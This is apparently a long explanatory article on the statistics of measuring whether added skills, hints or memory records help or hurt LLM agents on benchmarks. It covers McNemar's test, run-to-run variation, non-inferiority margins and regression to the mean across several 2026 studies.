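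For 150 of the tasks, the library holds a matching skill, meaning one made from the same task or a task of the same kind. The other 210 tasks have no matching skill. In the last condition, Quan and Liu gave the agent the matching skill directly if there was one, and the retriever's top result otherwise.

| Added text | Fitting skill exists (150 tasks) | No fitting skill (210 tasks) | All 360 tasks |
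|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| All 50 skills | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Five retrieved | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
| One optional hint | 46.0% | 11.4% | 25.8% |

The two groups of tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Without a skill, the agent solves 44.0% of one group and 16.7% of the other, so the effect of a hint has to be judged by comparing results within the same group.

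On the 210 tasks without a fitting skill, adding one hint that the agent had permission to ignore lowered the number solved from 35 (16.7%) to 24 (11.4%). The p-value is 0.043, meaning that if the hint made no difference, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 4% of the time. The sentence giving permission didn't prevent the loss from near misses, though it may have reduced it. Quan and Liu didn't test the same hint without that permission, so the size of any such benefit is unknown.

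Retrieving five skills barely changed the overall success rate, which was 28.3% with them and 28.1% without. With the skills, the agent solved six more tasks where a fitting skill exists and five fewer where none does. Retrieval therefore seems to help on one kind of task and hurt on the other, which a developer would miss by looking only at the last column. These differences are small, however, and a handful of tasks could go the other way in a second run.

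With all 50 skills in the prompt, the agent solved less than half as many tasks as it did with no skills. For 150 of these tasks, the prompt included the skill that fit the task, but success on them still fell from 44.0% to 18.0%. Quan and Liu point out that the experiment does not separate the effect of the much longer prompt from the effect of dozens of procedures for other sites.

Agents succeeded on 24.4% of all tasks with five random skills in the prompt, compared with 28.1% with none (p = 0.085). The random skills weren't strictly unrelated to the tasks, since all of them were procedures for finding economic data on official websites. Five skills drawn at random from 50 would also include the right one for the task about one time in ten. EconSkills doesn't test text from a different activity, so it can't separate the effect of a near miss's content from the effect of having any extra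 procedure in the prompt.

### McNemar's exact test

Both of these p-values come from a test for matched pairs that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Here, each pair is a task's outcome without the text and its outcome with it. A task that passes both times or fails both times gives no evidence about whether the text helps or hurts, so McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed.

Let b be the number of gains, c the number of losses, n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c. If the text makes no difference, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

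p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. If b and c are equal, the formula gives a value above 1, so the p-value is set to 1.

In the test of fitting skills, the skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, so n = 67 and m = 21. The probability of getting 21 or fewer heads in 67 tosses of a fair coin is 0.00153. Doubling this gives p = 0.0031, the value Quan and Liu report.

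The coin-toss model assumes that the flips are independent, but they probably aren't here, because the 300 pairs come from 100 tasks with three runs each. If a skill suits a task, it may well produce a gain in all three runs, and the formula then counts one piece of evidence three times. *SkillBrowser* (2026), which applies the same test to tasks repeated across several models, warns about this problem in its own results. A more cautious test averages the three runs and counts each task once. By that count, the skill improved 27 tasks and worsened 12, which gives p = 0.024. This still supports the conclusion that fitting skills help, but less strongly.

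A high p-value is not evidence that task outcomes stayed the same. For the five retrieved skills, the total number of successes over all 360 tasks differs by one, and p is 1.0. The formula gives exactly 1 whenever gains and losses differ by one, whether 3 tasks changed outcome or 103. The split by group shows that at least 11 tasks changed outcome here.

### Working out the flips behind a p-value

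Quan and Liu report the p-value for the optional hint on the 210 tasks but not the gains and losses it is based on. The counts below are reconstructed with the formula from the published success rates and p-values, and don't appear in the study.

The agent solved 35 tasks without the hint and 24 with it, so there must be 11 more losses than gains. Each possible number of gains then leads to a different p-value:

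| Gains | Losses | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 18 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 19 | 0.052 |

Only 7 gains and 18 losses match the published value. Here n is 25 and m is 7. The sum of C(25, 0) through C(25, 7) is 726,206. Dividing that by 2²⁵ (33,554,432) gives 0.0216, and doubling the result gives 0.043.

The other published p-values provide a check on the method. For all 150 tasks with a fitting skill, the net gain of 3 and the p-value of 0.711 imply 16 gains and 13 losses. Adding these to the 7 and 18 gives 23 gains and 31 losses over the whole benchmark. The formula then gives p = 0.341, the overall value Quan and Liu report. The reconstruction did not use that value, so the match is good evidence that the counts are right.

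The reconstructed counts look worse than the fall in success rate from 16.7% to 11.4%. With the hint, the agent failed 18 of the 35 tasks it had solved without it, and solved 7 of the 175 it had failed. Some of these results would have changed between runs even without the hint, and finding out how many requires repeated runs.

The same arithmetic shows that individual outcomes can change even when the success rate doesn't. On the 100 new tasks with a fitting skill, the agent solved 45 with no added text and 45 with the optional hint. For the 50 tasks from which the skills were made, the p-value of 0.581 implies 8 gains and 5 losses. Subtracting these from the 16 gains and 13 losses leaves 8 gains and 8 losses among the 100 new tasks, so 16 outcomes changed while the success rate stayed at 45%.

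The fitting skill had raised success by 8.3 points on those same 100 tasks when Quan and Liu presented it without the note. Perhaps an agent allowed to ignore hints also makes less use of good ones. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in the number of runs.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. An unpaired comparison of 35 out of 210 with 24 out of 210, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.12. Most of the variation in that comparison comes from some tasks being much harder than others, and pairing removes it.

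### How much weight the result can bear

The reconstructed counts give a drop of 5.2 percentage points on the 210 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.9 points. The data are compatible with a trivial effect and with one that eliminates more than half of the agent's successes. Quan and Liu also tested the optional hint on five overlapping groups of tasks, and only these 210 tasks gave a p-value below 0.05. Testing several groups raises the chance that one falls below that threshold by luck. The result is more credible, however, because this is the group in which harm would have been expected beforehand.

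The p-values of 0.043 for near misses and 0.085 for random skills come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that only near misses do harm. On the same 210 tasks, the agent had 11 fewer successes with the optional hint and 9 fewer with the five random skills, which is practically the same. Over all 360 tasks, the p-value for the random skills implies 18 gains and 31 losses, and an interval from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 0.2. Most of that interval is below zero, so a larger study might well find a definite loss from random skills too.

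The study covers one model, one benchmark and one agent design. In the library half, each task has only one run per condition, so the study can't show how much the success rates would vary if the agent tried again. The p-values account for chance in the direction of the flips, but they don't show which tasks the hint affected. gpt-5-mini is also far behind the leading models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might notice that a procedure is for the wrong site. The study's design generalizes best, especially the separate results for tasks with and without a fitting skill. Without that split, the optional hint's effect would have appeared as a drop from 28.1% to 25.8% (p = 0.341), which most readers would have overlooked.

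### Adding a bad text and replacing a good one

In EconSkills, the agent starts with no hint and the researchers add one. Some experiments start with a useful text and put a wrong one in its place. The drop that follows is often much larger, because it includes the loss of the useful text:

wrong − right = (wrong − nothing) − (right − nothing)

The first bracket is the effect of the wrong text, and the second is how much the right text would have helped the agent. Only the first measures whether an agent can ignore the wrong text.

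How harmful a text appears can depend heavily on whether it is compared with a useful text or with no text. In a small experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one "toxic", and another model attempted 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It succeeded in 23% of them with no skill, 40% with the useful skills and 20% with the toxic ones. Success with the toxic skills was 20 points lower than with the useful ones, but only 3 points lower than with no skill. The 3-point difference is about one task, and there is no estimate of the uncertainty.

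In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version of the replacement experiment. They had trained a small model to save notes in files during long tasks, because the software periodically clears the model's prompt, after which the notes are its main record of earlier work. The tasks were shopping, repairing software, answering research questions and building machine-learning models.

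The first time the prompt was cleared, the researchers made three copies of the run. They left the notes intact in one copy, emptied the files in another, and in the third replaced the contents with notes of the same length from a different task of the same kind. The state of the task and the number of steps left were the same in all three. This controls for more than an ordinary matched comparison does, because the copies share the whole first part of the run and differ only in what the agent can read afterwards.

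Emptying the files lowered average success by 14.1 points, and swapping in another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Because the agent did 2.6 points better with another task's notes than with empty files, the loss of its own notes accounts for the whole drop on average. Without the empty-file comparison, the 11.5-point drop would look like strong evidence that irrelevant memories mislead the agent.

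The average hides a difference between kinds of task. In shopping, empty files lowered success by 29.4 points. Swapped notes lowered it most on the research questions, by 16.7 points, so in shopping they were at least 12.7 points better than empty files. Since the overall gap is only 2.6 points, swapped notes must have been slightly worse than empty files across the other three kinds taken together. Notes from another shopping trip may still remind the agent how to approach the task even though they contain the wrong products, as with other bad hints that include some good advice.

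A comparison with the right text is still useful for evaluating the retriever. If a developer wants to know how much task success falls when the search returns the wrong skill instead of the right one, the full drop is the correct figure, because it includes the loss of the right skill's help. But the full drop shouldn't be reported as the agent's failure to ignore the wrong text.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons on a large scale in *HarnessMinusMinus*. Most of their report concerns ways to make agents cheaper to run, but one experiment varies only the instructions. It uses 2,133 simulated household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it in the fridge, in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. The tasks fall into six families. The agent, which runs on the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, can receive a paragraph of general guidance and a paragraph for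 the task's family. To make near misses, the researchers rotated the family paragraphs so that each task got the one for a different family.

These are the results of the first of three complete runs. Tokens count everything that the model read and wrote during a task:

| Instructions | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| General and right family | 66.2% | 31,100 |
| Right family only | 61.8% | 28,800 |
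| General only | 49.3% | 39,000 |
| General and wrong family | 48.5% | 43,000 |
| None | 42.3% | 34,100 |
| Neutral symbols of equal length | 41.1% | 43,300 |

Replacing the right family's paragraph with the wrong one lowered success by 17.7 points, while adding the wrong paragraph to the general guidance lowered it by 0.8. In the other two runs, the added paragraph lowered success by 1.4 and 0.4 points, so there may be a small real effect. Jiang and colleagues give gains and losses only for comparisons with the full instructions, so a McNemar test can't be run on this pair. Still, with more than 2,000 tasks in each run, a drop as large as the one in EconSkills would have been hard to miss.

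On average, near misses had little effect on an agent with a fairly small model, but they had a larger effect on gpt-5-mini. Differences between the settings could explain this. All six families of household jobs share the same rooms and basic actions, so the wrong paragraph is unlikely to send the agent to the wrong place, and some of its advice probably applies. But a procedure for the wrong central bank can send an agent to a website where it cannot complete the task.

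The neutral symbols control for length. Over the three runs, the agent succeeded in 41.4% of tasks with the symbols and 41.7% with no instructions, so the extra length by itself made almost no difference. Symbols are easier to ignore than a coherent text on another subject, so this is a lenient control.

Adding the wrong family's paragraph to the general guidance increased the agent's token use by about 10% per task. The agent made only slightly more calls to the model, 34.1 per task instead of 33.5, so most of the increase came from reading a longer prompt at every call.

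## Separating distraction from run-to-run variation

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 on the same task in another. If a tester had added an irrelevant skill before the second run, the drop would have looked like distraction. The tester therefore needs to know roughly how many gains and losses would have happened without the skill.

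### Why the same agent gets different results

The software running a language model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two runs of the same task soon produce different tokens, and those differences affect everything the model writes afterwards.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, they still diverged, but later. The hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it divides the work and which requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

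In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent had to add a method to a class in Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. In one run, it then searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Websites also cause variation between runs. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) list timeouts, slow page loads and occasional server errors. The content of live sites also changes. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points in success rates across three rounds of tests on live sites at temperature 0. It attributes this variation mainly to changes in the sites, but the coding results suggest that the models also contributed.

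Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to remove the randomness from agents that operate a desktop computer. They set the temperature to 0 and used software whose output doesn't depend on how it groups requests, but outcomes still varied. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time by 20.

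That last result matters for hints because a hint also changes the model's input. Even if the agent doesn't use the hint, the extra text slightly shifts the probabilities of later tokens, which can lead the agent to act differently. So a tester can't isolate the effect of a hint's content just by fixing the random choices.

### How many flips to expect when nothing changes

If an agent solves a task with probability p, then two independent runs have a 2p(1 − p) chance of producing one success and one failure, since each order has probability p(1 − p). The chance of such a flip is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and is highest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. Adding up 2p(1 − p) over all tasks gives the expected number of flips.

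Here is the sum for an invented benchmark of ten tasks:

| Tasks | Chance of success (p) | Chance that each flips | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| All 10 | 0.585 on average | | 2.0 |

When nothing changes between runs, an average of two tasks flip, and half of those flips are gains. Four or more tasks flip about one time in ten. The table of ten tasks in the first section had four flips, so if that agent varied as much as this one, those flips would be only weak evidence that the hint had any effect.

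The formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results added up. Plugging in the average success rate of 58.5% instead gives 4.9 flips, more than twice the right answer, because it treats every task as equally uncertain.

For a real task, p is unknown, but a tester can count the flips directly from two baseline runs. With more runs, the tester can compare every pair. If a task succeeds in s of r runs, the share of pairs that disagree is 2s(r − s) / (r(r − 1)). A task with mixed results over three runs therefore counts as two thirds of a flip.

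### How much coding and web agents vary

*ComponentBench* (2026) measures run-to-run variation directly. GPT-5 mini, the model used in EconSkills, attempted 278 web-interface tasks twice under identical conditions. It passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) covers the strongest models with published repeat runs. It uses five runs per task from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Depending on the model, 27.3% to 42.4% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four runs.

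In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score varied little across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though 16 of its 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

These studies report variation in different ways, so the table converts each result to the share of tasks whose outcome would change between two runs. Some entries are ranges because a task with mixed results over five runs has a 0.4 chance of changing between two runs if the split was four to one, and a 0.6 chance if it was three to two.

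| Study | Tasks | Published result | Flips between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComponentBench* | Web interfaces | Outcomes of two runs | 17% |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | Online shopping, agents without added skills or memories | 12–19% mixed over three runs | 8–12% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Desktop programs, GPT-5 | About 42% mixed over ten runs | 8–23% |
| *AgentLens* | Coding | 50% mixed over five runs | 20–30% |
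| Sediqin and colleagues | Command line | 27–42% mixed over five runs | 11–25% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Software repair | Median standard deviation of 1.5 points | About 22% |

The last conversion works because, if tasks vary independently, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of p(1 − p), which is half the expected number of flips. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks. Squaring that and doubling the result gives about 112 flips.

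Most of these rates lie between 10% and 25%, and newer models' results still vary between runs. A stronger model's results will flip less often on tasks that have become easy for it, but testers tend to move on to harder tasks. The measured rates are also unstable. Sediqin and colleagues repeated a set of professional tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns. The score moved between pass, partial and fail on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one campaign, and on 46.0% of 50 of those tasks in the other.

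### The WebArena-Lite audit

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks with and without guide text. A guide describes a route through the site, the fields to fill in and what to check, but doesn't give the answer. Human reviewers went through the runs that the automatic check had marked as failed and counted a run as a success if the agent had done what the user asked.

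With a limit of 25 steps, the agent solved 57 tasks without the guides and 63 with them. Of the 34 tasks whose outcome changed, the agent solved 20 only with the guides and 14 only without them (McNemar's test, p = 0.392).

The 14 losses could reflect run-to-run variation rather than guides distracting the agent. The audit has only one run per task in each condition, and at flip rates of 10% to 25%, this variation alone would change the outcome of about 17 to 41 of the 165 tasks. The audit also doesn't test irrelevant hints, because the guides were meant to help.

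The comparison at 15 steps happens to include a small control group of 22 tasks that had no guide, so the agent ran without one in both conditions. Two of these tasks (9%) still flipped, one in each direction, compared with 11 of the 143 tasks that had a guide (8%). Two flips are far too few to estimate the rate precisely (95% interval about 1% to 29%), but these results don't suggest that the guides caused extra flips.

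The 25-step result is harder to attribute to run-to-run variation. Only 13 tasks flipped at 15 steps, and if run-to-run variation were that low at 25 steps too, 34 flips would be far more than expected. But longer runs have more chances to diverge, and Gan and colleagues didn't repeat the baseline at either step limit, so we can't tell whether run-to-run variation explains the 34 flips.

They also cite step counts, which they consider stronger evidence than the net score. On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with a guide, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. But this compares failed runs with successful ones, and failed runs are often long because the agent continues until it reaches the step limit. Rerunning the agent without a guide would probably show a similar drop on tasks that failed the first time and succeeded the second.

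### Running the baseline against itself

The remedy is to repeat the baseline and count the gains and losses that appear with no hint. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for a simulated robot arm in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* When the arm seems to be stuck, a small program called the corrector takes over for 40 steps and then hands back control. The researchers ran each starting scene once with the corrector and twice without it.

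On a task with a hammer, the robot succeeded in 54.0% of episodes on its own. The corrector rescued 63.5% of the failed episodes, but a plain rerun rescued 43.2% of them. The corrector also spoiled 29.1% of the successful episodes, while the rerun spoiled 36.8%. Scaled to 1,000 episodes, of which 540 succeed and 460 fail at first, the results are:

| Second run | Rescued | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
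| With the corrector | 292 | 157 | +135 |
| Plain rerun | 199 | 199 | 0 |
| Difference | +93 | −42 | +135 |

A second attempt without the corrector would have achieved about two thirds of the rescues. A plain rerun also spoils more episodes than the 157 spoiled with the corrector, so those 157 are not evidence that the corrector does damage. On another task, turning a QR code, the corrector rescued 40.7% of failures and the rerun rescued 43.3%, so the corrector had no detectable benefit there.

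The net effect is +135 with or without the subtraction, because a rerun produces as many gains as losses on average. A tester therefore needs the rerun to count how many tasks a hint helped or harmed, but not to measure the average change.

The rerun should take place alongside the hint runs, like the other conditions. Across eleven sessions with the same code and the same 324 episodes, the uncorrected robot's success rate spanned 14.5 points. Chance alone would produce a span of about 9, and Sheng and colleagues could not explain the rest.

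Subtracting the rerun's total flips from the intervention's can understate the intervention's effect. The corrector changed the outcome of 449 episodes and the rerun changed 398, a difference of only 51 flips despite a net gain of 135. The difference is too small because a change that makes an agent more consistent also removes some of the random flips. For example, if a hint raises a task's chance of success from 0.5 to 1, the outcome differs half the time between a baseline run and a hinted run, and just as often between two baseline runs. Subtraction then gives zero, even though the task now always succeeds.

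Repeating the hint condition as well solves this. If p is a task's chance of success without the hint and q its chance with it, then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (q − p)²

The first bracket is the flip rate between the two conditions, and the second adds the flip rates within each condition. For the task that goes from 0.5 to 1, the result is 0.5 − ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25, the square of the 0.5 change in its chance of success. Summed over all tasks, the expected result is zero only if the hint changed no task's chance of success. Two runs per task in each condition are enough to estimate this sum, although the estimate will be noisy on a small benchmark.

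### How many tasks a claim of "no harm" needs

A small test will usually miss a real drop in task success, so a high p-value doesn't show that irrelevant hints do no harm. The test may have had too few tasks to detect a drop.

This mistake is also common in research on model compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

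A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no harm. Before the test, the tester chooses a margin, the largest drop they would accept, say 3 percentage points. After the runs, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate. If its lower end is above −3, they can claim that any drop caused by the hints is smaller than 3 points. A claim of equivalence is stricter and needs the whole interval to lie between −3 and +3. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), which describes this procedure, advises basing the margin on something that matters in practice, such as a service agreement. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when a retrieval agent should call a verifier, set a 2-point margin before the full run.

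The WebArena-Lite result shows why testers have to choose the non-inferiority margin before they see the data. The guides raised success by 3.6 points, with an interval of roughly −3.3 to +10.5. They would pass the test with a 5-point margin and fail it with a 3-point margin, so a tester who chose the margin afterwards could report either outcome.

The width of the interval depends on how many tasks flip. If a share f of N tasks flips and the hint has little effect on average, the 95% margin of error is about

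1.96 × √(f / N)

When 20% of tasks flip, a benchmark of 360 tasks, the size of EconSkills, has a margin of error of 4.6 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 850 tasks. Even then, a harmless hint would pass a 3-point non-inferiority test only half the time, because any observed drop would put the lower end of the confidence interval below −3 points.

For a better chance of success, the tester needs more tasks. Singh's formula is

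N = f × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

where m is the margin as a fraction. The 1.645 allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a hint harmless when the true drop equals the margin, which is slightly more lenient than using the 95% interval. The 0.842 gives a truly harmless hint an 80% chance of passing. These are the numbers of tasks for one run per condition:

| Tasks that flip | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin |
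|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 687 | 1,546 |
| 20% | 495 | 1,374 | 3,092 |
| 30% | 742 | 2,061 | 4,637 |

Singh uses the formula to plan equivalence tests, but it underestimates how many tasks they need. An equivalence test can fail because the estimate is too high or too low, so a test planned with the formula has a 60% chance of passing instead of 80%. With 20% flips and a 3-point margin, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,900 tasks.

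Few agent benchmarks are that large, so most testers will have to repeat tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise caused by rerunning a model from noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeating tasks reduces only the rerun noise, but that was the larger of the two in most of the evaluations Wang examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest difference that counts as significant from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

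If a hint has no effect on any task, running each task four times per condition narrows the confidence interval as much as using four times as many tasks. The 360 tasks would then give the same precision as 1,440, enough for a 3-point margin at a 20% flip rate. If the hint helps some tasks and hurts others, the repeated runs give that precision only for its effect on those 360 tasks. Estimating its effect on agents' work in general would still require more tasks.

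Small effects still take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 repair tasks takes 9 complete runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures account only for variation between reruns.

By these standards, the household experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports a claim of little harm better than most experiments do. Run-to-run variation can flip the outcomes of at most half of its 2,133 tasks, and even then the margin of error would be 3.0 points. The added near miss lowered success by only 0.8 points in the first run, so a true average drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely for that agent.

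## Finding which tasks are gained and lost

Repeated runs can also show which tasks a hint affects, because a tester can compare how often each task succeeds with and without it. A task that passes all four runs without the hint and none with it is much more likely to be affected than a task whose result changed only once.

*VibeMemBench* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for coding agents in more detail than any other study so far. Its main conclusion is that the same hint tends to help a model that struggles with a task and harm a model that can already do it, but chance alone would produce most of the pattern behind this conclusion.

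### How the experiment works

The benchmark has 111 tasks from 90 software projects, including bug fixes, new features and configuration changes. Automatic tests decide whether the agent succeeded. The hints come from 3,634 runs on earlier tasks in the same projects. The agent attempted each task four times in each of these conditions:

- It received no added text.
- It received a verified record, which is a short note on the cause and fix of an earlier bug.
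- It received a fixed passage of six everyday sentences.
- It received the top-ranked record from one of four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM), which are programs that store an agent's past runs and search them.

Fan and colleagues tested three models, deepseek-v4-pro, glm-5 and kimi-k2.7-code, in every condition. They tested two more, glm-5.2 and qwen3.8-max, only with no text and with the verified record. They left out the Claude and GPT models because of cost.

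They verified the records with another model, deepseek-v4-flash. For each task, they tried several candidate records, picked the one with the most successes in four runs, and kept the task only if that record beat the baseline. The chosen records raised this model's success rate from 43.2% to 78.6%. The researchers acknowledge that picking the best of several noisy results favors lucky ones, so some of that gain would disappear in a rerun. On the other five models, the same records raised success by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and all five confidence intervals include zero.

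### The unrelated passage

The everyday passage mentions a cat on a sofa, sunny weather and a library that closes on Mondays. These are the results:

| Model | No added text | Unrelated passage | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | −3.4 | −8.1 to +1.4 |
| glm-5 | 55.0% | 54.3% | −0.7 | −5.6 to +4.1 |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% | 69.1% | −0.7 | −5.2 to +3.8 |

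All three intervals include zero, but a loss of about 8 points remains possible for deepseek-v4-pro. None of the three models would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

The passage is also a lenient test, because Fan and colleagues didn't match it in length to the retrieved records, which average 65 lines in their analysis of failures.

A shorter run is not good evidence that the agent used the verified record. All five models needed fewer steps with the verified records, but deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5 also needed fewer with the irrelevant sentences about the cat and the library. For deepseek-v4-pro, the reduction was 2.7 steps per run with the verified record and 3.2 with the irrelevant sentences. For glm-5, the reductions were 10.9 and 7.8 steps.

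### Records from the memory systems

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better with the retrieved record than with nothing. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Added text | deepseek-v4-pro | glm-5 | kimi-k2.7-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | −4.3 | −5.4 | −1.8 |
| SimpleMem | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| MemoryOS | −2.5 | +2.0 | −3.8 |
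| A-MEM | −4.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Unrelated passage | −3.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Eleven of the twelve results suggest harm, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. All four systems in a column share the same baseline runs, so if a model was lucky in those runs, all four look worse than they are. Only the interval for Mem0 with glm-5 (−10.6 to −0.5) excludes zero, and one such result among twelve comparisons could easily be luck.

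On average, the retrieved records lowered success by 2.4 points and the unrelated passage lowered it by 1.6. The 0.8-point difference could come from the records' content or their greater length, but the experiment is too small to distinguish it from zero.

Retrieving more records didn't help. The success rate of deepseek-v4-pro was 67.1% with no Mem0 records in the prompt and ranged from 61.7% to 65.5% with one to five.

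### The headroom finding

Headroom is the gap between an agent's baseline success rate on a task and 100%. A task that the agent always solves has no headroom, so a hint can only leave the success rate unchanged or lower it. Fan and colleagues call this the ceiling and measure it by counting successes in the four baseline runs.

The researchers gave deepseek-v4-pro and kimi-k2.7-code identical records in 444 cases, one for each pairing of four memory systems with 111 tasks. Both models' success counts changed in 118 cases, and in 64 of those they changed in opposite directions. In 61 of the 64, the model with the weaker baseline gained and the stronger one lost. The researchers conclude that a record's value depends on how much room the model reading it has to improve. None of the eight record properties they compared, including length and how closely the record matched the task, separated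 the 64 cases from the rest.

One of the 64 comes from the cfn-lint project. The record was only a list of file names. Without it, kimi-k2.7-code never found the right part of the project and failed all four runs. With it, the model used one of the file names to find that part and succeeded twice. But deepseek-v4-pro, which had solved the task in three of four runs without the record, started writing a new 121-line rule when given the record and failed every time.

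The most striking loss is on aiohttp-7907, a task from a Python library for web connections. With no added text, deepseek-v4-pro solved it in all four runs by working out how the library should handle a request to upgrade a connection. A-MEM added a 334-line record to the prompt, containing another bug's report, the steps to reproduce it, and instructions from the earlier run. The agent then edited the error handling in the file that the record discussed, and failed all four times. With a one-line record from Mem0 instead, the same model solved the task in all four runs.

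The counts alone are weaker evidence than they look. If eight runs contain four successes and four failures, all the successes fall in the same condition by chance in 1 of 35 cases, and the researchers picked this task from hundreds of comparisons. The case is convincing because the agent followed the record to the wrong file.

### Regression to the mean

How many times an agent succeeds at a task in four runs depends partly on luck. If a tester picks the tasks with the highest counts and runs them again, the new counts will be lower on average, because some of those tasks were picked for lucky results that won't repeat. The counts of tasks picked for low scores will rise on average for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even if the agent and prompt haven't changed.

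Suppose an agent runs a benchmark of 100 tasks four times. It solves 50 easier tasks with probability 0.95 per run and 50 harder ones with probability 0.6. The chance of solving a task in all four runs is 0.95⁴ = 0.815 for an easier task and 0.6⁴ = 0.130 for a harder one, so on average 40.7 easier tasks and 6.5 harder ones reach the maximum of four successes.

| Group by baseline count | Tasks | Successes in baseline runs | Successes in the next four runs | Change |
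|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four out of four | 47.2 | 188.8 | 170.3 | −18.5 |
| Three or fewer | 52.8 | 121.2 | 139.7 | +18.5 |
| All | 100 | 310 | 310 | 0 |

The ceiling group loses about 10% of its successes, and the other group gains the same number. If the tester had added an inert hint before the second set of runs, it would have seemed to lower success on the tasks the agent could already do and raise it on the rest.

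Real agents regress in the same way. In the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the model Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of single runs but solved only 49.1% of tasks in all five runs. So of the tasks it solved in one run, it would fail about 23% at least once in four more runs with the same setup.

Regression to the mean can also produce the headroom finding. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving each task in each run, and the record has no effect. A model's count of solved tasks then rises mostly after an unlucky first run and falls mostly after a lucky one. So if one model's count rises and the other's falls, the one that rose usually started lower.

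The binomial distribution gives the exact figures for this case. Of the cases in which both counts change, half change in opposite directions, compared with 54% in VibeMemBench. Of those with unequal baselines, the weaker starter gains in 96.5%, compared with 61 out of 64, or 95%. Fan and colleagues also found that opposite changes become more common as the gap between the two baselines widens, and the calculation produces that too:

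| Difference in baseline successes | Opposite changes observed | Expected with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 (0%) | 29% |
| 1 | 34 of 65 (52%) | 42% |
| 2 | 18 of 24 (75%) | 69% |
| 3 or 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 93% |

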